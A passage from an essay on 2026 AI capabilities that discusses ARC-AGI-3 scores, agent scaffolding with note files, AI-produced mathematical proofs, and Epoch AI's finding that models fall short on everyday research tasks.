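| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% | Reasoning kept between moves |

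The middle row is fair evidence for the view that intelligence needs explicit hypotheses. The trained circuit already had most of what it needed to play the games, but it played them badly until people set it up to write down a theory and test it.

But Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's tests without the providers' memory features, the best score rose from under 1% in the spring to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in December. In those tests, models carry forward only the notes they write themselves. So training now does much of what Zeng and colleagues had to build around GPT-5.6. Defenders of scaling can count that as a success for training, but it may not have come from larger models, since the companies also changed their data and reinforcement learning.

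The contest entries support the same conclusion as the commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, on the public leaderboards. It runs an open language model without internet access. On the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs independently, and another agent revises their answers. On the games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code. They learn each game only through these files and their context, without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than one component.

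That is close to Chollet's original proposal, in which neural networks guide a search over programs. He seems to have underestimated how much of this a general language model could do. The model generates the candidate programs, often supplies the language they are written in, and increasingly determines whether a search is run at all.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. The games are small, their mechanics are deterministic and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

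### New theorems, borrowed ideas

Kaarel had predicted that gradient descent could never invent most mathematical concepts directly, at any feasible scale. The year's results in mathematics are the hardest test of that view so far. An internal Claude model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm without human input, as Anthropic describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). OpenAI's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same month, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*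 (November 2026) relays the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified and explained the result.

Systems built on neural networks can now do more than recombine what people have already worked out, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to cover most of what mathematicians do. The spanning-tree algorithm needed ideas that the experts on the problem didn't have.

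The ideas vary in novelty, though, and one can prove a great theorem with other people's concepts. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The experts who examined the proof accepted it, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that it lacked proper credit for the human work it rests on.

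Kaarel's actual claim holds up better than the slogan because it was about what small changes to the weights can find. He allowed that a system produced by gradient descent might invent concepts by thinking, and these systems fit that exception because they wrote out long chains of reasoning. He also said that this could require something beyond the methods in common use, and the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models may be such an addition.

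Models performed much worse on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks the group's staff had done, and none met the group's standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65% against that standard.

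The two findings are consistent once we account for how ideas are checked. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of producing a good new idea on each attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it will produce about five good ideas on average, and has a 99% chance of producing at least one. A proof checker will identify the good ones. Without a checker, the model has to pick them out from about 4,995 bad ones. Epoch AI's models were poor at this, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Most research is more like Epoch AI's tasks than like a formal proof.

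Checking doesn't fully explain the mathematical results either. A proof checker given random strings would practically never receive a valid proof, just as the evolutionary search that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran solved nothing without a language model to propose programs. The trained circuit has to produce good proposals often enough for the search to find them, and reasoning in writing lets it build a long proposal from steps it can manage. On ARC, researchers can remove the notes or the program tests and rerun the puzzles to measure how much each contributes. They can't easily do this for a theorem that a model has proved once, so estimates of how much each part contributed to the proof are still mostly a matter of judgement.
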